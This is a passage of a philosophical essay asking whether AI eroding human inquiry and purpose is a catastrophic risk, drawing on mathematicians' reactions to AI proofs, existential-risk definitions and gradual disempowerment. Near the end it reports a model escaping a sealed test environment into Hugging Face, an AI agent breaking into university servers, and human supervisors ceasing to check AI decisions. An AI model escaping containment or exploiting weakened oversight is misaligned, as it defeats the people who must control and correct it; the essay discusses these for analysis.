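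Lederman rejects this argument with a thought experiment. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think less of Fleming's life, because he still saved all those people. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters because of what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding, or the solution to a practical problem.

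The example works only because the alien never told anyone on Earth. If it had left the recipe for penicillin in a London library and doctors were already using it, Fleming's rediscovery would have saved nobody. AI is more like an alien that shares its discoveries. So even if being first has no value in itself, researchers usually have to be first for their discoveries to be useful.

Lederman next considers "service", meaning work that meets other people's important needs. He thinks such work makes the worker's own life go better, and he accepts that a world without it would lack something good. But he denies that this world would be worse overall. Many people hate their jobs, and he finds it narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

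He also considers what people could do instead. They could take up what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", such as running marathons. They could work on their own characters, which no machine can do for them, or seek understanding for its own sake, since a person can fully understand something without being the first to discover it. He adds, and Moran would agree, that in philosophy people would still have to weigh the arguments and make up their own minds, even if machines came up with all the new arguments.

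None of this removes the dread. "I was trained to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it," he writes. He compares his grief to that of old people in Val Camonica, the Alpine valley where his in-laws live. The local dialects, which have words for every stage of preparing a chestnut, are dying out. The old people mourn them but don't want to go back fifty years, to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Similarly, he thinks a world where work is no longer needed could be far better than ours and still give him good reason to grieve.

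Lederman most dreads a future in which machines' work is as incomprehensible to people as people's work is to cockroaches, a comparison he takes from the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He says he is not a star, but he understands enough of what others are discovering to feel part of a joint effort. He could lose that feeling even if he had never hoped to be first at anything.

### Being first, understanding and contributing

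Someone who makes a discovery may value being the first to know it, understanding it, or contributing something that other people want. A researcher usually gets all three together, so it is hard to tell which one matters, but in other activities people can get one without the others.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now easily beat a club player. The club player was never likely to be the first to discover anything about chess. She still understands a position when she works it out, and she still gives her opponent a good game against a person, which is what the opponent wants. Lederman points out that chess has never been more popular.

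The best players have more to lose. Jason Polak, commenting on the essay, wrote that computers have made the world championship less interesting because so much of it is now technical preparation. The Go champion Lee Sedol had wanted to be the best. He retired after losing to AlphaGo and said that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

Suppose a student adds up odd numbers and notices that the totals are all squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. She draws the squares as grids of dots and sees why. To enlarge a grid from *n* − 1 dots on each side to *n*, she has to add an L-shaped border of 2*n* − 1 dots, which is the next odd number. The proof has been known for more than two thousand years and nobody needs hers, but she understands it as well as anyone. AI doesn't change that, though she may be tempted to use it to look up the explanation,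 as she might with a textbook.

In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard mentions a PhD student who was stuck on a lemma, a small result needed for a larger proof. ChatGPT proved it at the first attempt, and the student wondered what the point of it all was. The younger student described above was just as unnecessary to mathematics, but she had never expected to contribute to it.

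In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson asked what people would still be for if AI could do almost any task as well as they can. He suggested that being first has always mattered less in science than it seems. If Einstein hadn't discovered relativity, someone else would have later. But we would have missed Einstein's thought experiments with trains and a falling elevator, so a discoverer can also contribute a personal way of seeing the subject.

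Aaronson expected people to stay special partly because they can make so little. He never wanted to frame a picture by an AI, since he could generate a thousand others that were just as good. A person doesn't live long enough to make that many, so their choice of one to share means something. This argument is plausible for pictures, but only because people value them partly for who made them. It is less plausible for theorems and medicines, since a patient doesn't care how many other drugs the machine could have designed.

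### Mathematicians whose problems AI solved

OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson writes in *Shtetl-Optimized* that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

She was already trying to read the proof that night. She texted that the paper was so badly written that nobody could follow it without AI, and that its central construction was "some alien craziness". But she also thought there might be another proof with a more natural construction, and that people had a lot to learn from "the aliens". She can never be the first to prove the conjecture, but she still wanted to understand it and had a question of her own about it.

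Of the losses people attribute to AI, losing the chance to make a discovery oneself depends most directly on speed. If a machine had needed two centuries to prove the conjecture, Moshkovitz would have had time to prove it herself.

Aaronson soon had a similar experience. In 2009 he and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about formulas that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. They proposed that if the formula is fairly simple and its result isn't nearly constant, at least one bit must noticeably influence the result. The conjecture limits what quantum computers can do with random data. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum computer on a yes-or-no question by repeatedly looking up the most influential remaining bit until the rest hardly matter.

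In November a startup announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, obtained with an internal Claude model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, said he was satisfied to have been right, awestruck, and disappointed that people hadn't found a proof first. He was also tired from seeing so many solutions, and wondered when anyone would have time to digest them. He hadn't yet understood the proof, though four other researchers had already written an explanation of it. For him, the proof at least answered a question he had posed. It was probably harder on the graduate students who had built their research around proving the conjecture.

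In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in September that he no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem. If he proved any more, it would be for his own or other people's "enjoyment or edification".

Buzzard was more cheerful when a machine finished a translation before he did. He had a five-year, £1 million grant to translate a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and one of Anthropic's models translated a complete proof in 11 days. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated the company and explained that he still had work to do, since he had also promised a document to help people explore the modern proof, and the model had translated an older proof. But he lost less than Moshkovitz did, because mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s and he had never hoped to discover whether it was true.

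Others were distraught. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, as saying he cried and woke his daughter. "They have annihilated my field of research," he said. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University explained his grief by citing a letter in which Archimedes predicted "no lack of discoverers" to add to his theorems. Strogatz feels Archimedes was writing to people like him.

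Strogatz wants to belong to a conversation that has lasted two thousand years. Understanding a machine's proof perfectly would not be enough, because he would also have to contribute something that others will build on. Mathematicians can go on writing for their successors, but they would know that those successors could get the same theorem, or a better one, from a machine.

### Whether mathematicians can value something else

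In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should be rewarded less for being first and more for digesting proofs, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". One proof that still needs digesting is that of the Riemann hypothesis, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody has read it through, and Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

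De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, redefining a proof as something that gives people insight they can share. They make a good point that mathematicians still lack this insight, but the redefinition is confusing because the Riemann hypothesis has a proof in the ordinary sense.

Rewarding whoever claims a result first can also get in the way of understanding. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing on a conference slide what he considers his best theorem, without writing up the proof. He hoped a young mathematician would write it up, but later realized that by claiming the result he had removed the incentive to do so. An AI company that claims hundreds of results at once may have the same effect on hundreds of subjects, unless mathematicians start giving more credit for explaining results.

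But Tao's proposal may only work for a while. Moshkovitz was already using OpenAI's Astra model to find out what the paper claimed. If AI becomes better than people at explaining proofs, nobody will need mathematicians to explain them either. Mathematicians could still understand the proofs, which nobody else can do for them.

People would also need time to understand machines' proofs. Hampshire (2026), in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*, writes as someone just starting out and is not consoled by the thought that people can still study and admire these proofs. Mathematicians are paid to prove theorems, and he expects to be left with "some time for math in the evenings". The mathematician Pierre Deligne once said that mathematics let him earn a living "by playing" (quoted in Fortune, 2026, from an essay by Michael Harris). People may still do mathematics for fun if nobody pays them, but someone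 who has only the evenings will probably understand less than someone who has made a thirty-year career of it. In *Proofs and Prompts*, Henry Bradford worries that bright young people may no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort that mathematics takes.

Fast answers from AI directly threaten people's chance to discover something first. They also threaten people's chance to contribute where others want only the result, such as a drug or a theorem. They threaten understanding less directly, by tempting people to skip the work it takes and by making it harder to earn a living while doing that work.

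### Purpose when machines have solved everything

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world in which machines do everything useful better than people do. Lederman recounts its argument that loving parents in such a world might give up even raising their children. If you would snap at your child and a robot wouldn't, insisting on raising the child yourself might be selfish.

Bostrom nonetheless thinks such a world could contain purpose. His best argument is that people can adopt goals that require their own effort. Someone who wants to climb a mountain, for example, can't achieve that by taking a helicopter. Similarly, a mathematician could work on a solved problem without looking at the solution. On Friedman's view this would still be real inquiry, since the mathematician doesn't yet know the answer.

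The best objection is that a goal people invent for themselves can replace the challenge but not the feeling of being needed. Tourists now ski the last degree of latitude to the South Pole, and they may find the trip as hard and as beautiful as Scott did, but nobody is waiting to hear what they discover. Polak thought most people could not find real meaning in life without goals that go beyond games. Lederman replied that academics may be worse than other people at finding meaning without such goals, because they love their jobs so much.

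Lederman also suspects that Bostrom is wrong about some kinds of care, because the value of people helping each other might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better. A girl can want her father to read to her even if someone else would read better. People can therefore still be needed when others want something from them in particular, but hardly anyone wants a theorem from a particular mathematician.

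In *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*, Chapman (2026) uses "eucatastrophe" to mean a sudden turn of events that averts disaster. He expects people to lose some meanings and gain others, as they always have. His strongest argument is that people who fear a solved world have been looking for meaning in the future, whereas "meaning is only ever right here and right now". On this view, if AI left people with nothing to hope for, they would lose only a way of avoiding the present. The student drawing her grids of dots would still have what matters, however far AI advanced.

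But some activities get their meaning from what people expect to follow. Archimedes could enjoy his theorems in the present, but he couldn't have written that letter if he had expected no successors. Chapman could answer that this meaning, like others before it, will fade and be replaced. He may be right, though people have usually had longer to find replacements. He also says that work is meaningful only for a minority, but that doesn't console people like Lederman, who belong to that minority.

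### Losing a purpose and losing self-understanding

People can lose a purpose without understanding themselves any less. A surgeon may have a strong sense of purpose but never wonder why she works so hard. Lederman expects to lose his sense of purpose, but he can explain in detail what he values, how his upbringing led him to value it, and why his grandchildren might be right to value something else.

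Other people have started asking such questions because of AI. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, reports that Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". He said mathematicians had to ask why they do mathematics at all before they could work out their new role. AI's fast answers have led the people most affected by them to ask more about themselves, which is evidence against the displacement premise, although mathematicians are unusually practiced at keeping questions open and the shock is only months old.

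Purpose and self-understanding are connected. Lederman writes that for people like him, losing work would mean losing "a central way we have of making sense of our lives". However, a man who still thinks of himself as an explorer when nothing is left to explore is mistaken about himself. If he gives up that idea, he will be sadder and understand himself better. But his self-understanding would suffer if he then stopped wondering what else he might be.

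The difference matters because the conclusion of the four-premise argument is that people will lose their self-understanding, and mathematicians' grief is not evidence of that. An argument about lost purpose could succeed even if people asked more questions than ever, but it would need separate reasons to call the loss a catastrophe. The remedies also differ. Mathematicians can give more credit for explaining proofs, and universities can keep paying them to do it, but neither would help someone who no longer wonders about their own life.

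A loss of purpose might still lead to a loss of self-understanding in the next generation. Mathematicians are asking why they do mathematics because they have spent their lives doing it. Aaronson's 13-year-old daughter joked in September that she had maybe two more weeks to become a mathematician. If she never becomes one, she won't have that reason to ask, though she may find another.

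## Whether this is a catastrophic risk, and how it compares with physical danger

A mathematician who loses her purpose may suffer badly, but humanity can survive many such losses. The gravity premise is the much larger claim that losing self-understanding would be a catastrophe, distinct from other AI risks and worse than physical ones. Any of the three parts of this claim could be true without the others. To test them, suppose the rest of the argument is right and fast answers will lead most people to stop asking what their lives are for.

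### Definitions of existential catastrophe

The risk researcher's definition of existential risk, a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, goes back to Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts the possible outcomes into four classes. These depend on the idea of technological maturity, roughly the most productive power and control over nature that anyone could ever achieve.

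- Human extinction: people die out before they reach technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: people survive but never reach it.
- Flawed realization: people reach it, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: people reach it with good prospects and later ruin them for good.

A world where AI answered every technical question and people stopped inquiring would be better described as flawed realization than as stagnation. The AI would probably bring technological maturity sooner, so people would have cures and cheap energy, but nobody would be asking what to do with them. If people stopped asking only after centuries of living well with such technology, this would be subsequent ruination.

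In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He classifies these catastrophes by their permanent outcome: a world without people, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's reason for defining existential risk in terms of humanity. Humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, and if they fail, the "capacity to push towards what is best" will vanish from the world. That capacity consists largely of asking whether things could be better. If people permanently lost it but stayed alive and well, part of Ord's reason for fearing extinction would still apply. This supports the gravity premise better than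 anything its defenders have written.

However, Ord also says that "humanity" should include any new moral agents that people create, and Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth for a similar reason. Suppose AI systems became moral agents and asked what was best more carefully than people ever had. There might then be no catastrophe under either definition, even if no human ever asked anything again. Someone who would still find this outcome terrible cares about human inquiry in particular, which neither definition captures.

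In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses whether to define existential catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. Suppose people could start asking questions again whenever they liked, but there was a 95% chance that they never would. Their potential would be intact, so this would not be a catastrophe under the first definition, but it might be under the second because their future would probably be much worse. Convergence Analysis mentions a similar case, in which humanity keeps its potential but fails to "use it well", but leaves it for another post.

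### How large the loss would be

A woman could run a bakery, bring up three children, sing in a choir and die at 88 without ever asking what her life was for. She might have missed something, but her life would plainly have had a great deal of value. A world of ten billion people like her would not be a dystopia in Ord's sense.

A better argument for a large loss is that people who stop asking questions keep the mistakes they have already made. In 1700 slavery or serfdom was legal in most of the world. If everyone had stopped asking moral questions then, people today might still own slaves and use AI to manage them. We are probably making serious moral mistakes too, which our descendants will notice only if they keep asking. On this view, the baker's society needs to keep asking questions even though she can live well without asking many.

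That argument is about what is right, though, and people could keep debating it even if they never thought about death. Reform can also start with only a few people asking questions. In 1787, twelve men founded the London committee that led the campaign against the British slave trade, and Parliament abolished the trade twenty years later. The twelve succeeded because many other people were willing to reconsider when someone raised the question. So a catastrophe of this kind would require nearly everyone to lose that willingness, which is a much greater loss than losing the habit of wondering.

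### What could make it permanent

Skills can disappear when one generation fails to pass them on. Krook compares them to muscles that weaken without use, and expects that people who had handed their decisions to AI might need a long time to recover. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father controlled her money and much of her life under a court order from 2008 to 2021. But she toured and performed complicated choreography during that time. The order restricted her, rather than a lack of skill, so her case provides little evidence about how fast people relearn things.

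Greek writing is a closer example. When the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, their script disappeared, and Greeks seem to have had no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet. A whole society can therefore lose an important skill for many generations and still get it back. Asking questions should be easier to recover than writing, because four-year-olds do it without lessons.

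Institutions might be harder to replace. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop developing human abilities because they expect AI to take over the work. The damage can start before AI is good enough to do that work. For example, if people stopped applying to study philosophy or theology because they expected machines to do the thinking, universities might close those departments. They would then struggle to reopen them because nobody would have trained new teachers.

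The loss might also last because people failed to notice it. The German philosopher Dieter Mersch raised this possibility in an interview with the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung on November 21. According to *AI真正危險不是超越人類 哲學家警告：人類文化恐走向平庸* (2026), a summary in Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報), Mersch thinks the real danger is that people will keep lowering what they expect of their own intelligence and creativity until they see no difference between a machine's output and human thought. He says colleagues tell him that their students' essays have finally improved since AI arrived. He agrees that the essays are more readable, but misses the awkward ones in which a student looked at something in a way no teacher had considered.

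Mersch also argues, from theorems by Kurt Gödel and others about the limits of formal systems, that AI can never step outside its mathematical framework and make a new start in thinking. That is a risky prediction after the past year, but his warning doesn't depend on it, because people can lower their standards however good the machines are. Once they have forgotten what a surprising essay was like, they have no reason to complain that there aren't any.

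Several things could reverse the loss. Children will go on asking why people die, and parents will have to respond. The works of Plato and Rilke would still exist, and a few readers in each generation would be enough to revive interest in them. People also resist changes they dislike. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes recent accounts of slow AI catastrophes for including only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies, people organize, strike, vote and rebel, sometimes because they expect a danger that hasn't arrived. Jedlička also lists reactance, the tendency to push back against pressure. Warning people that nobody will ask questions in 2060 could therefore help prevent that outcome.

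This objection is weaker against the loss of inquiry than against the losses Jedlička discusses. People who lose their jobs or their vote know it and get angry, but people who have stopped wondering may not miss anything. Resistance would have to start with somebody who noticed, such as a teacher like Mersch or a father who realizes his daughter hasn't asked him anything for a month. There are many such people now, and the loss would be permanent only if they disappeared almost everywhere, so a decline lasting a few generations is more plausible than an endless one.

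### Other accounts of slow catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their civilization without any AI rebelling. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because these systems depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and with them their influence over what the economy produces. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favor, which would make them richer still.

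Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. People might remain prosperous but have less and less say over an economy devoted mainly to AI systems' own projects. Or AI systems might outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. The change would be hard to reverse because anyone who resisted it would fall behind competitors who didn't.

Competition doesn't make the loss of inquiry permanent in the same way. A company that insists on human managers may go bankrupt, but a woman who thinks about death on the bus to work loses nothing to her rivals. If machines did most of the work, she would have more time to think. People can also keep asking questions after losing all their power, as Boethius did when he wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy* in about 524 while awaiting execution.

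So the two losses are distinct, and the idea of lost inquiry also exposes a gap in the idea of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call a social system aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want. If people took their wants from AI without ever asking whether they were good ones, and the economy promptly satisfied them, the system would count as almost perfectly aligned. Kulveit and colleagues do worry about AI's influence on culture, but their definition gives no reason to object to this outcome. We can object to it on the self-understanding premise, which implies that people should be able to question what they want.

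Krook's account of lost autonomy is closer. He imagines an artificial general intelligence, a system that can do nearly everything people can, acting in people's best interests and advising them better than they could advise themselves. It would then seem foolish to decide anything alone, and humanity would end up like an adult under a legal guardian. Krook argues that no benefit could make up for this, and compares people who accept the arrangement to the "happy slaves" whom slaveholders cited in their own defense.

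The comparison with slavery assumes the loss of freedom it needs to prove. A man who lets an app choose his dinner can ignore it tomorrow, but a slave can't leave. To show that the man would lose his freedom, Krook needs his further claim that institutions will come to resist human decisions, as when an insurer refuses to cover anyone who overrides the machine. The man would then lose his freedom even if he questioned everything. Krook's danger therefore overlaps with the loss of inquiry only when people defer to AI because they no longer think to ask whether they should.

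Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover, with accumulative ones. In Jedlička's summary, accumulative risks are fairly mild harms that add up until society collapses, including manipulation by AI assistants, attacks on computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A decline in questioning could be another such harm, leaving society less able to cope with shocks. But it would then be a contributing cause of an ordinary catastrophe, which would be terrible because society collapsed.

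The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats the loss of purpose as a separate category of AI risk, alongside extinction and extreme suffering. He calls it "ikigai risk", from a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. Machines would be more creative than people and do all their jobs, and people wouldn't know what they had left to contribute. Harvey Lederman dreads the same loss, but his essay illustrates that people can lose their purpose and still understand themselves well.

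None of these accounts includes people who are free, influential and busy with things they enjoy but who no longer examine their lives, so the claim about self-understanding adds a little to them. Most of the frightening details in warnings about self-understanding, such as lost jobs, lost skills and dependence on machines, belong to risks that others have already described. Without those details, we are left with the baker's world, which is hard to call a catastrophe unless her society has also lost the ability to correct its mistakes.

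### Whether AI can do great physical damage

Eisikovits ranked the philosophical danger above the physical one mainly because he thought the physical one was small. In the essay that Scientific American reprinted in 2023, he compared AI with COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people, and with the atomic bombs that killed more than 200,000 in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wrote that AI was "nowhere near" being able to do such damage, because existing systems performed specific tasks, couldn't plan the steps toward a large goal, and had no independent access to enough critical infrastructure.

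His first reason is now out of date, since OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on a single mathematical problem and solved it. The second has weakened too. In 2026 OpenAI meant to test a model in a sealed environment, but the model escaped and got into the data platform Hugging Face. In November the Liberty Times carried a headline about suspected Chinese hackers who gave an AI agent only simple instructions. The agent found an unknown software flaw by itself and broke into a university's servers.

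Neither incident was remotely comparable to a pandemic, so Eisikovits is still right that AI hasn't done damage on that scale. But he can no longer argue that it obviously couldn't. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) takes the year's reports of AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Hugging Face breach. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball writes that the operators could have switched the model off at any time "had they been paying attention". He thinks that saying the AI went rogue shifts responsibility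 from the company to the machine.

Ball is right about who was responsible. But it is little comfort that a disaster would need careless people, because there are plenty of them. Chemical plant operators who forget to close a valve can poison a town as badly as a saboteur can.

Much of this year's argument began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from and that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate.

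The estimate does look like a guess, but if so, the true figure could be higher or lower, and Ball's criticism is not evidence for either. He also doesn't support the gravity premise. The dangers he wants people to take seriously are fraud, AI-generated images of child abuse, copyright violations, and fake videos that undermine democracy. Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still rank the loss of self-understanding below all of these.

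Sasha Mudd's position is harder to place. In 2024 she was more worried about a society without the virtues of learning than about rogue AI, but in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (September 2026) she was more concerned that people can't take extinction seriously enough. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what people can make and what they can imagine. People can imagine one dead child, but a thousand become a statistic, and nobody can picture the end of humanity. With nuclear war they can at least picture a mushroom cloud, whereas losing control of a superintelligence is an abstraction.

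If Mudd is right, people can't reliably judge which danger is worse. They can easily picture a bored student pasting an essay question into a chatbot, so that danger may feel larger to them than extinction, which they can't picture. Eisikovits ended his essay with T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper", but the line doesn't help us compare the two dangers.

### An illustration: comparing expected losses

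One difficulty for the gravity premise is that extinction would destroy self-understanding too, along with everything else. If both outcomes were certain and permanent, losing self-understanding could be worse than extinction only if a life without it were worse than no life at all. Few people believe that about the baker's life. A defender can still argue that losing self-understanding is a smaller loss than extinction but so much more likely that it is the graver risk.

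Whether that works depends on the product of three numbers: the chance that a loss happens, the share of life's value it takes away, and the share of the future for which it lasts. The figures below are invented. They are based on the assumption that humanity would otherwise have a million years ahead of it, with each year worth the same.

| Outcome | Chance | Share of value lost | Share of the future affected | Expected loss |
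|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction soon | 5% | all | all | 0.05 |
| A permanent loss of self-understanding | 50% | one-tenth | all | 0.05 |
| The same loss for one century | 50% | one-tenth | 1/10,000 | 0.000005 |

In expected value, a 5% chance of human extinction is as bad as a 50% chance that a decline in self-understanding permanently makes the future a tenth less valuable. But if humanity would otherwise last a million years and people recover from the decline after a century, the expected loss from the decline is only one ten-thousandth of that from extinction. Making the decline certain would only double its expected loss. So for anyone who cares about the distant future, how the two risks compare depends almost entirely on whether the decline would be permanent, and the evidence is weakest on that question.

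People who care mainly about the near future get a different result. If each year counts 2% less than the one before, the next century carries about 86% of the future's total weight. The expected loss from the century-long decline is then about 0.043, nearly as much as from extinction. A parent who thinks mainly of her children and grandchildren could reasonably worry about both the decline and extinction.

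The share of value lost matters as much as the probability of losing it. At his trial Socrates said that the unexamined life is not worth living. If that were true, losing self-understanding would take away nearly everything, and a 50% chance of losing it permanently would be ten times as bad as the 5% chance of extinction. But then the baker's 88 years would have been worth almost nothing. If Hubinger is right that the risk of extinction is more than 10%, even a certain and permanent loss of a tenth of the value would be less bad than that risk.

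Nobody knows any of these numbers. The 50% is especially doubtful, since the experiments on learning and persistence lasted weeks at most and tested skills such as fractions. The calculation can't establish which danger is greater, but it implies that a defender of the gravity premise needs to show that the loss would be close to permanent, that it would take away most of what makes life good, or that extinction is very unlikely.

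### Whether one worry distracts from the other

Eisikovits complains that far-fetched fears about AI obscure its subtler harms. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who thinks that claims about existential threats may hide real dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Ball adds that alarm can serve as advertising, because a technology that could wipe out civilization must be very powerful. Someone who fears extinction could make the reverse complaint, that essays about the human spirit distract from the need for secure laboratories.

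Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of this in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

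This is good evidence that people can hold two worries at once, but it doesn't settle what happens in parliaments and newspapers, where time and space are limited. The experiments also measured concern soon after people had read a few headlines, whereas Stilgoe's smokescreen would presumably take years to form. Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction with harms like bias, not with a loss of self-understanding, which is harder to report on or legislate against because it has no victims to interview and no obvious legal remedy.

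The worries about self-understanding and physical danger compete less than the complaint suggests, because they call for different people to do different things. The security engineers who protect data centers can't do much about whether teenagers think about death, but philosophy teachers can. The worries would compete if someone used one as a reason to dismiss the other. In a scenario Bostrom made famous, an AI with the job of making paper clips destroys everything in its way. Eisikovits came close to such a dismissal when he called this scenario science fiction.

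### How the two dangers could combine

People who have stopped questioning would also be bad at supervising AI. Krook describes a study by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use generative AI in their work. Those who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about its output. The finding isn't strong, because people judged their own thinking, and those who trust a tool may have good reason to. The study is still relevant because it describes the sort of people who will be checking AI's work.

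Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a month about a power grid, and 10 of them are seriously wrong. Its supervisor checks the decisions with some suspicion and catches half the mistakes, so 5 bad decisions take effect. Engineers then improve the AI until it makes only 5 serious mistakes a month, but the supervisor has grown used to its being right, stops asking questions, and catches none. The grid still gets 5 bad decisions a month, so if one of them can cause a blackout, the improvement hasn't made anyone safer.

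Mudd's column suggests a similar problem for society as a whole. She quotes a New York Times editorial's confident claim that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". She replies that enough people must first recognize that something they find useful and exciting is a serious threat. For that to happen, somebody has to ask awkward questions about a product that everyone else likes, and others have to be willing to consider them. People who get their answers from AI might well ask it whether AI is dangerous and accept the answer.

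This could matter more than the direct loss. Suppose, in the illustration, that a century of poor questioning raised the chance of extinction from 5% to 6%. That would add 0.01 to the expected loss, 2,000 times the direct loss from the century itself. Someone who cares about the distant future would then have a strong reason to protect human questioning, but mainly because it helps to prevent a physical catastrophe.

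However, it would have to be the right sort of questioning. A safety engineer can spend forty years scrutinizing an AI's logs without wondering what her life is for, and a man who thinks about death every night may still approve whatever an AI proposes at work.
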